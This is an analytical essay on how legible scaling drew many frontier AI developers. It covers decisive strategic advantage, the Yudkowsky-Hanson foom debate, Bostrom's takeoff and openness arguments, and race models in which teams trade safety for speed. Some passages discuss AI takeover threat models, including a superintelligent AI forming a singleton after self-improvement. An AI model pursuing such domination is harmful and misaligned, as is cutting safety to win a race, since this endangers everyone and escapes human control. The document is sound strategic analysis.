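# How a legible scaling path drew many well-funded rivals into frontier AI

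## What a decisive lead is and why the number of rivals matters

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The leading developers in late 2026 are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google, all American companies. Chinese companies, smaller startups and state-backed programmes also train large models. Early writers on the dangers of AI often pictured far fewer rivals, with one project or a handful reaching advanced AI well ahead of everyone else.

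The number of rivals matters for safety because it affects how far ahead any one developer can get. A developer with a large enough lead might be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world, and might also have time to stop and check whether its system is safe. A developer with several rivals a few weeks behind probably can't do either.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes on the book, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction,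 since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

A lead is the distance between the best developer and the second best. It can be measured in capability (how much better the leader's system is on a given day) or in time (how long the runner-up needs to reach the leader's current level). When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every year, and the runner-up follows the same path six months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(6/12), or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month instead, a six-month lead is a factor of 2^6, or 64. According to Grace's notes, leads between technology projects have historically lasted a few months to a few years. Whether a lead of that length could be decisive depends mostly on how fast AI is improving while the leader holds it.

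A lead is decisive only if it is large enough for the leader to overpower everyone else and lasts long enough for the leader to use it.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, doubted that a small group could ever get a large enough lead. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the tools are good enough to make up for the difference in size. He roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to equal a $10 trillion effort, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. That figure is dated because leading developers are no longer small. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion. An organisation spending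 that much would need only about a 120-fold jump to reach the same $10 trillion, though Anthropic's closest rivals have grown as well.

The early Cold War shows how the second requirement can fail. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the years from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both sides knew the monopoly would be brief. Some senior American officers wanted to strike before it ended, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower was appalled by the likely death toll. Bostrom separates having an advantage from being willing to use it, but Pimpale includes willingness in the definition, so an actor has a decisive advantage only if it could plausibly bring itself to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its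 own. By that definition, the American monopoly was probably never decisive.

The number of rivals affects both requirements, though the count alone can mislead. The lead is the gap between first and second place, so adding weak projects does not shorten it. A single strong rival can eliminate it, and the more strong projects there are, the more likely it is that one is close behind the leader. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, the first project to start might finish before the others had begun. Pimpale thinks the present kind of AI would take months to years, long enough for several projects to be making that transition at once with no large gap between them.

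A developer can also have the best technology but no decisive advantage if it sells that technology to others. Grace notes that if many parties control copies of the same powerful system, the system may outperform the rest of humanity without any single owner becoming dominant.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier developer trains such models itself, unlike the many firms that adapt or resell models made by others. A serious project has enough money, staff and computing power to stand a real chance of reaching the frontier, whether or not it has done so yet.

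Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce its errors. The resulting model has a broad command of language and of many facts, but it is not yet a good assistant. Post-training then refines it with worked examples and rewards for good results. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days.

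Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If it ran at 40% of that rate, it would need about 1,700 years to train GPT-4, while ten thousand such chips would need two months. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate. These figures are uncertain. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores, and when it tried that method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

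A developer with enough money can buy chips and much of the data it needs. It can't hire the right staff as reliably, because few people have experience keeping thousands of chips working together for months and noticing early when a training run is going wrong. Nobody has a good measure of that skill, which is one reason people who count developers tend to measure compute instead.

### Legible paths and secret insights

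A path to better AI is legible when outsiders know the method, can predict the gain from following it, and can buy the inputs. Anyone with enough money can then work out roughly what it would cost to catch up. The opposite is a secret insight, a trick that one group has found and that others do not know to look for. A lead based on such a secret lasts roughly until others learn it.

Until the United States used the atomic bomb in August 1945, no outsider could be sure that one would work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the one secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, and that the United States gave this away by using it. He estimated that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it, and that other countries would need only "a few years" to build their own bombs. The Soviet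 Union had tested one in August 1949, before the book appeared, so Wiener was largely explaining something that had already happened.

Those four years also don't measure what the knowledge was worth by itself, because Soviet scientists had material from spies and an official American account of the project, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, that came out within a week of Hiroshima. Moscow printed some 30,000 copies of a translation. Wiener gives a clearer example from wartime research, in which secrecy delayed a result without preventing it. The same integral equation came up in three secret projects whose teams could not talk to each other, so each team had to solve it afresh, which took perhaps six months to a year.

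Even after 1945 the bomb was only partly legible. The physics was public and the payoff was obvious, but American censors had withheld most of the chemistry, metallurgy and weapon engineering, and no one could buy enriched uranium or a plutonium reactor. As a result, only a state could follow the United States. Large language models came to satisfy all three conditions. Researchers published the main methods, newcomers could use scaling formulas to estimate how much a larger model would improve, and companies without chips could rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

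That third condition depends on a few suppliers. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A shortage or a government ban can make inputs that are for sale this year unavailable the next.

### How many rivals depends on where the line is

How many rivals a leading developer has depends on the threshold for counting them. At the lowest threshold, every organisation that trains its own language models counts. Stanford HAI's chart of who produced notable AI models in 2025 gives a rough idea of that number. It lists 20 organisations, including universities, but it draws on a hand-picked dataset, so the full number is certainly higher.

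A stricter count includes only developers with a competitive product, one that customers would choose for at least some paid work. This is hard to judge from outside. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released its R1 model and wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, as Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a stock-market panic is weak evidence that a product is competitive. Cloutier and colleagues do think that two Chinese models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The makers of both models belong in this count even if neither has ever had the best model.

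Few companies are at the very top, and observers disagree on how many. In March 2026 Stanford HAI found four companies within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work like those in chess. A model that is d points ahead should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI meant winning about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, in sixth place and 79 points behind Anthropic, should still win about 39% of votes against it. But votes on everyday questions can easily miss a large difference on hard technical work.

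By late November, Gul counted three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Parekh saw only two contenders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026) also counted two in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, but seems to have meant Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI in financial trouble.

Lawmakers have wanted something firmer and have mostly settled on training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets it at 10^26, counting later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it falls further behind the frontier as computing gets cheaper. By about the middle of 2025,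 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the European threshold, from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, when the level of compute that set GPT-4 apart in 2023 will be fairly ordinary.

Which count to use depends on the question. The projects in the top count determine how large the lead is today. The middle count is more useful for questions about money, since a rival with a good enough product can take customers and push down prices without ever being first. The lowest count is mainly useful for tracking who might become a serious project later, and DeepSeek's arrival suggests that this is worth doing.

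### The explanation to be tested

One explanation for the crowded field is that the scaling path became legible and then visibly profitable. From 2020 on, outsiders could see from published scaling results how much models would improve with more computing power. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed that the public wanted the product, and the revenue that followed showed how much customers would pay for it. On this account, each success by a leader also encouraged others to compete with it. Parekh puts OpenAI's yearly revenue at about $70 billion at its current pace, a little behind Anthropic's.

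Any of several other causes might explain a good part of the entry in these years. One was cheap capital. Interest rates were close to zero in 2020 and 2021, and investors were funding many kinds of expensive ventures. But rates had risen steeply by the time ChatGPT came out, so if cheap money was the main cause, entry should have slowed in 2023.

Chips were also more plentiful than in earlier years. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. But chip supply is a flawed rival explanation for the rush into AI because it was partly a result of that rush, as chipmakers expanded to meet AI developers' orders. It also does little to explain why some companies trained frontier models while others with the same access to chips did not.

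National policy may be the hardest of the three to separate from the others. Governments have paid for models, supplied computing power and treated AI as a contest between states. Pimpale quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on a "race to achieve global dominance". If policy was the main driver, entrants should cluster where governments offered support, even when they had little prospect of profit. But officials could also read the scaling papers and revenue figures, and a national programme started because of them would be evidence that the legible path drew entrants in. The most useful cases are therefore those where dates and documents show what an entrant had seen before it committed money.

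## 2008–2020: How many serious projects early AI risk writing expected

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on their shared blog about whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a second debate in 2011. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself so quickly that it becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours.

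This debate and Bostrom's later book were mostly about how many projects would matter at the end, and much less about how many would start. People often remember them as assuming that only a few projects would ever try, but the texts don't quite support that.

### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps every improvement to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart saw years before almost anyone else that people could use computers to build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools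 need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart never had a chance of taking over the world. Engelbart bought his chips and electricity from other companies and could not improve either, so his gains did not compound. A project that did more of its own work in-house might do better, and Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology as an example. If a hundred groups were trying to build self-replicating machines and one succeeded a week before the others, that week might be enough, because by one estimate such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But he added that the winner would still have to design weapons, and that machines would probably become self-replicating by degrees, which would leave the runners-up with versions that were nearly as good. He was willing to believe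 that nobody would ever get a sudden advantage in nanotechnology.

He thought AI was different, partly because progress in AI depended more on insight, which would widen the gaps between projects. He also expected projects to have trouble using each other's gains. In 2008 nobody could buy learned knowledge and add it to a new AI system, because every system had its own design. He argued that even two AIs running the same code would form separate concepts of an apple and would need a special language to exchange them. An improvement would therefore stay with the project that made it and help that project make the next one.

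How much sharing mattered depended, in Yudkowsky's view, on how steeply the technology improved:

- On a smooth path, nobody takes everything, even if the competitors share nothing.
- On a somewhat steep path, one competitor pulls ahead if they keep their work secret, but not if they share it.
- On a path with cliffs, a single discovery can let its finder take over even after years of sharing.

He put nanotechnology in the middle group and AI in the last.

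Hanson replied that most new technologies start out in a confusing variety of designs, then settle on a standard one. After that, firms gain by sharing, and a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats a group with a common stock of parts and knowledge. He also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor outdoes the others. With more competitors, the best one has a smaller lead over the second best but a larger lead over the average. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, but the two disagreed about which factors would be strongest in AI.

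Hanson allowed one case in which a small group might gain a large advantage. If researchers learned to copy a human brain into software when computers were already cheap, the first group with a working copy could run many copies at once.

The most quoted passage comes from the 2011 rematch at the trading firm Jane Street, where Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a team much like the small AI teams of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He guessed that the field needed about ten more major insights. On that view, progress depended on a handful of very good researchers, and large budgets would not help much. He wasn't very afraid of governments, since their attempts to develop AI had so far produced nothing.

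Hanson compared Yudkowsky's scenario to a Bond villain inventing a whole arsenal on a private island. Past revolutions had spread more widely. He said roughly half of farming's spread came from neighbours copying the first farmers and marrying into their families. Companies that move to Silicon Valley accept losing secrets through departing staff because they gain other companies' secrets the same way. He thought the scenario had a small chance of happening and was glad someone was working on it.

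Hanson has turned out to be right about sharing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate's predictions, calls him the clear winner on this point. AI developers settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement made for one purpose often helps with many others. Hanson also does better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The scoring favours Yudkowsky for expecting AI to arrive before copied brains and for dismissing Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson found promising. These results don't settle what happens once AI systems do most of the research themselves, which was the centre of Yudkowsky's argument.

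Neither man described a route to advanced AI whose cost an outsider could estimate. Yudkowsky came closest when he mocked an acquaintance who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as people were willing to spend it. He compared this to hitting the problem with "a really big rock", a way of hoping for AI without understanding intelligence. The price was absurd, but the belief that spending could make up for missing insight was a better guide to the following decade than the search for ten insights. It also allows for more rivals, since a company can raise money much more reliably than it can plan a discovery.

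### Bostrom's chapter on a decisive lead

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a more conditional answer to the same question. According to Katja Grace's notes, he compared the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to go from about human level to far beyond it, with the length of past technology leads, which was usually a few months or years. If the takeoff is longer than the lead, the second project begins its takeoff before the first finishes.

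Even if projects overlap, the runner-up may fall far behind if progress is speeding up. A simple model from the 2008 debate shows why. Yudkowsky imagined chip designers who are software running on the chips they design. They take 18 months to double their speed. The next doubling takes another 18 months of their own time, but only nine calendar months because they now think twice as fast. The third takes four and a half months, and the whole series of doublings fits within 36 months of the start.

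A second team following the same path three months behind would stay within one doubling of the leader for more than 33 months. Shortly before month 36, the leader would reach 128 times its original speed while the second team was at 8 times, though still only three months behind. Yudkowsky said that events would not follow this model, and physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but the model shows how a race can look close until very near the end.

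Grace objected to this step. Until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving it, most of its improvement comes from the outside world. Rivals can draw on the same outside progress, so they are probably improving about as fast. The model leaves this out because each team in it learns only from itself. How much the runner-up suffers therefore depends on when a leading project stops needing other people's ideas, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about.

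Bostrom next asked how large the winning project would be. He thought it would probably have to be big if it reached superintelligence by a route other than AI. He left the size open for AI, where a small team might succeed if most of the necessary insights were already public and only had to be put together. He also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. A government programme might employ thousands of engineers but answer to five officials, so a large project would not guarantee that many people shared the power.

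He expected states to take an interest if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. They might watch the leading projects or take them over. Large projects would be easy to watch, but a small one designed from the start to stay secret would be hard to find. States might also fail to see the explosion coming, for instance if companies and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous.

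The last step in the argument is whether the winner would use a decisive lead to form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems. He thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to do this than a group of humans with the same lead.

The chapter does not forecast the number of projects. A fast enough takeoff can produce a single winner even in a crowded field, and two projects can stay balanced if takeoff is slow enough.

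### OpenAI's founding and the case against openness

Some people in the field took the danger of a single leader seriously enough to start OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no person or small group could have AI superpowers alone. He was promoting OpenAI in public, and founders have other motives too, but his explanation fits a fear of one dominant owner much better than a fear of too many competitors.

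Wide access to AI does not require many developers, however, since one company could sell the same system to a billion people and still be the only one able to build the next version. OpenAI's plan went beyond wide access because it promised to publish its research, which would help other developers as well as users.

Two years later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom examined what such a policy might do. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. Bostrom agreed with Musk that this makes it harder for a small group to control the future, but it also makes it harder for the leader to slow down.

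Suppose that making a finished AI system safe takes six more months of work. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough competitors, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without the safeguards. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled this mechanism mathematically in 2013. Having more developers near the front creates both the protection Musk wanted and the pressure that worried Bostrom, so it is difficult to get one without the other.

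Openness also affects which developers can compete. In a fully closed field, each project has to make every discovery itself, so a lab with twice the staff has more than twice the chance of winning. In an open field where only one final insight is missing, the chance is roughly proportional to size, so small groups have better odds than in a closed field. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, publishing the algorithms helps whoever can afford the most computing. Bostrom did not claim to know which bottleneck would apply.

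He saw less harm in early openness, since most of what developers published in 2017 would have spread anyway before AI became dangerous. A lab could share its work at first and stop later. But a promise to share does little to reassure anyone if the lab can withdraw it, and OpenAI later became much more secretive.

Labs published partly out of altruism and partly to attract researchers. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all presented their work regularly, and talented young researchers preferred employers who let them build a reputation, so a lab that kept everything secret would have had trouble hiring. Even commercial rivals therefore had a reason to show one another the scaling path, years before anyone knew how much it would be worth.

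### What the surveys counted

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was the first to try counting artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects systematically. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), he found 45 projects working on AGI, which he defined as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. All of the larger ones were in the United States or allied countries.

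*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries, 60% more than the survey three years earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from a better search, which added Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers. The wider search showed that 70 projects had been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had started, for a net gain of two.

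Most of the 72 projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed the four largest as Google's DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The Lausanne projects were trying to model the brain, which is very different from training a large language model. Only five of the 72 were in China. Nine had military connections, mostly through basic research, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project anywhere.

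The survey counted projects working towards AGI even if they lacked the money or computing power to get there, so a reader could still believe that there were only a few serious projects. If a serious project also needed those resources, DeepMind and OpenAI clearly qualified in 2020, but most of the others didn't.

The survey was also a poor guide to who might become serious later. It excluded some AI groups at major technology companies because they worked on narrower problems, though their owners could have funded a much larger effort at any time. It included research labs at Baidu, Tencent and Microsoft, but measured what those labs were doing, which was much less than their parent companies could afford. Asking which rich companies might change their minds, and why, would have been a better way to predict competition than using the survey's count.

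The survey does offer some support for Hanson, because the projects did not seem especially secretive or isolated. About half published their code, and many were connected through shared staff, parent organisations or joint work.

### Who expected few projects

Yudkowsky argued that one project would win, but he didn't assume that few would compete. His nanotechnology example had a hundred competitors. When Hanson pointed out in 2011 that many people would have powerful computers in their basements, Yudkowsky treated whether one basement would get ahead of the others as a separate question. He largely took for granted that the winner would be a small team with unusual insight, though in a 2013 paper reprinted in the collected debate, he said he could not rule out a large agency that used huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Byrnes have since made new arguments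 that one project could get far ahead of the others.

Hanson argued that there would be many participants, who would trade with and learn from each other. Paul Christiano, in his dissent from Bostrom's chapter, expected much the same in peacetime. In wartime, he thought groups would keep forming coalitions and sharing technology within them until "at most a handful of competing factions" remained. Of these writers, only Christiano argued that few competitors would remain, and by competitors he meant alliances of many developers.

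Bostrom did not predict how many serious projects there would be. In 2014 he wrote that the outcome depended mainly on the speed of takeoff, and in 2017 he added that openness would bring more developers close to the frontier. OpenAI's founding pitch came closest to assuming a small field, since its stated purpose was to prevent one group from having the technology while everyone else went without.

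None of these writers tried to estimate how many companies would enter if the method was public and the main obstacle was the cost of computing. Bostrom's 2017 paper had most of what such an estimate needed, because he saw that if algorithms were shared, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. But he had no way to tell investors how much a model would improve with each extra dollar.

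## 2013: A race model of how extra teams shrink the lead

Hanson expected the best competitor's lead over the second best to shrink as more competitors joined, but he gave no numbers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model for calculating this effect. They took the number of teams as given and worked out how much safety each team would give up to win.

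### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability c is drawn independently at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.4 but leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

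Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ sets how much ability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points and recklessness rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, the teams are so close that almost any of them can win by being slightly more reckless than the rest.

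### The gap between first and second

The lead in capability exceeds a given amount Δ when one team has some capability x and the other n − 1 teams all fall below x − Δ. Adding up the chances for every possible x gives a probability of (1 − Δ/µ)^n. Armstrong and colleagues use the corresponding density, n(µ − Δ)^(n−1)/µ^n.

The average lead is the area under (1 − Δ/µ)^n between 0 and µ, which is µ/(n + 1). The same result follows without calculus, because the n capabilities cut the range from 0 to µ into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the lead is one of those pieces.

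| Teams | Average lead | Chance that the lead exceeds 0.2µ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33µ | 64% |
| 5 | 0.17µ | 33% |
| 10 | 0.09µ | 11% |

Going from two teams to ten raises the best team's average capability from 0.67µ to 0.91µ. It raises the runner-up's much more, from 0.33µ to 0.82µ, because the runner-up starts further below the ceiling. Hanson had also said that more competitors would put the best one further ahead of the average, and this holds in the model, where that distance grows from 0.17µ to 0.41µ.

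### How the lead limits safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so a win is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by cutting its safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher level than that without being overtaken. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level equals its lead.

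If µ and e are both 1, average safety equals the average lead, 1/(n + 1), so the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The risk is lower when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε, and since winning instead of losing is worth s, it gains εs. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 1/n, so the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

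Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. At µ = e = 1 the risks are again 67% and 83%, but at higher values of µ an extra team can make the race safer. With µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. In this case only weak teams gamble, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

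The model is more useful for showing whether each change raises or lowers the risk than for forecasting percentages, since nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers.

### What a legible path changes

Armstrong and colleagues explained in a footnote that the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but they did not know how hard AI was or "what routes are most likely to lead there", so they could not tell how much their resources would help in the race.

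On a legible path, a team can estimate what its own budget will buy and what any rival's will, if it knows the rival's budget. That moves the field towards the case where capabilities are public. At µ = e = 1, the change in information adds 17 percentage points of risk with two teams, but only about 3 points with five teams. Going from two uninformed teams to five adds 30 points. On these figures, the extra teams that a legible path attracts could matter more than what teams learn about each other.

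The danger from public information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states by adding a parameter m, called decisiveness, that sets how reliably a small lead produces a win. When m is low, luck often decides the race.

Learning about a rival can then raise or lower the risk. Two states that discover they are far apart in capability may compete less, while two that discover they are close may both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, public information becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time. A race is never riskier when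 states don't even know their own capability than when they do.

They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one and it is clear how research ability turns into success. A legible path fits that description, so the 2013 warning about information probably still applies to it. In the satellite race, one of their historical cases, Eisenhower gave speed a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, failing with a launch in December and succeeding in January. The case shows how a close and visible rival can speed up a programme, although a failed satellite launch endangered far fewer people than the disasters in the model.

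More recent models let developers choose how fast to go, and in most of them, having more developers increases the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical number, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

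Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each lab races harder when there are more labs. In Gan's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates engineering to AI that outdoes top experts. A rule binding all three would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario as an input, so the comparison is only illustrative.

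Gan's model has a more hopeful result about openness. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Knowing how capable a rival is gives a lab a reason to hurry, but sharing everything removes the advantage it would gain by hurrying. In a field where the general method is public and the latest improvements are secret, labs have that reason to hurry and can still gain most of that advantage.

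### Where the shrinking lead depends on the assumptions

A uniform distribution has a fixed maximum, so adding teams puts them closer together below it. Armstrong and colleagues considered only this distribution, and the calculations below are extensions that are not in their paper.

Suppose instead that capability follows an exponential distribution, in which most teams are weak, a few are much stronger, and there is no upper limit. However capable the runner-up is, the leader's margin over it follows the same exponential distribution as a single team's capability. The average lead therefore equals a single team's average capability, whether there are two teams or two hundred. Under a Pareto distribution, where extreme values are even more common, each new team increases the average lead.

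| Distribution of capability | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (lead as a share of the maximum) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Normal (in standard deviations) | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Exponential (in multiples of the mean) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (in multiples of the minimum) | 1.33 | 2.03 | 2.84 |

Economists have studied the same gap because, in some markets, the best firm can charge a markup equal to its advantage over the next best. In *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (2016), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues derived how the gap behaves when there are many firms. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), going from 10 firms to 1,000 only about halves the gap.

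It's hard to say which row describes AI developers, partly because the answer depends on the scale used to measure the lead. If budgets follow a Pareto distribution and capability rises with the logarithm of the budget, then capability follows an exponential distribution. As more teams joined, the richest developer's lead in dollars would grow, but its expected lead in capability would stay the same.

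Real companies also look at who is already competing before deciding whether to enter, so entrants are not random draws. The formula µ/(n + 1) is a reasonable guide only if newcomers are about as likely to be strong as the incumbents.

### Leads measured in time

Extra teams shrink the lead more reliably if arrival times are random. Suppose each of n teams has an independent, exponentially distributed arrival time with an average of T. When the first team succeeds, n − 1 are still working, and the average wait for the next success is T/(n − 1). This result also extends the 2013 model.

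If T is two years, the average lead is two years with two teams, six months with five and under three months with ten. The chance of having the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example before a second team arrives falls from 78% to 37% to 11%. The lead stayed constant under an exponential distribution of capability because capability had no upper limit. Arrival times have a lower limit because no team can finish before the race starts, so with more teams, more of them finish early and close together.

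An exponential waiting time fits a search for a lucky insight, where a team that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that has just begun. It fits a legible path less well, because teams with similar budgets would tend to arrive at similar times, and the lead would depend more on who started first and who spent more.

### Copying and feedback

All these calculations treat the teams as independent, but real developers learn from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances at its own speed, a, plus δG from copying the leader, where G is the gap between them and δ is the rate of copying. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where the two speeds match. Doubling the rate of copying halves this gap. The number of teams does not appear in the formula, though a larger field is more likely to include one good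 copier. But if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, v rises and the gap widens.

Copying also slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead in time suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* takes two figures from a published scenario, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months. With a six-month lead, those figures imply that the follower initially gets about 80% of its speed from copying, but nobody has measured that share directly.

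Leads on the voting site Arena shrank as the field grew. In early 2023, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, which means OpenAI's would win about 76% of votes between the two. By March 2026, first and second place were eight points apart, which gives the leader about 51%. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) also found that the frontier had become more crowded, although developers kept their advantages in particular categories.

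Raman and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns help laggards catch up, since a developer can improve most easily where it is furthest behind. More competitors or faster copying would produce much the same scores, so the narrowing fits the 2013 model but does not show that the number of teams caused it.

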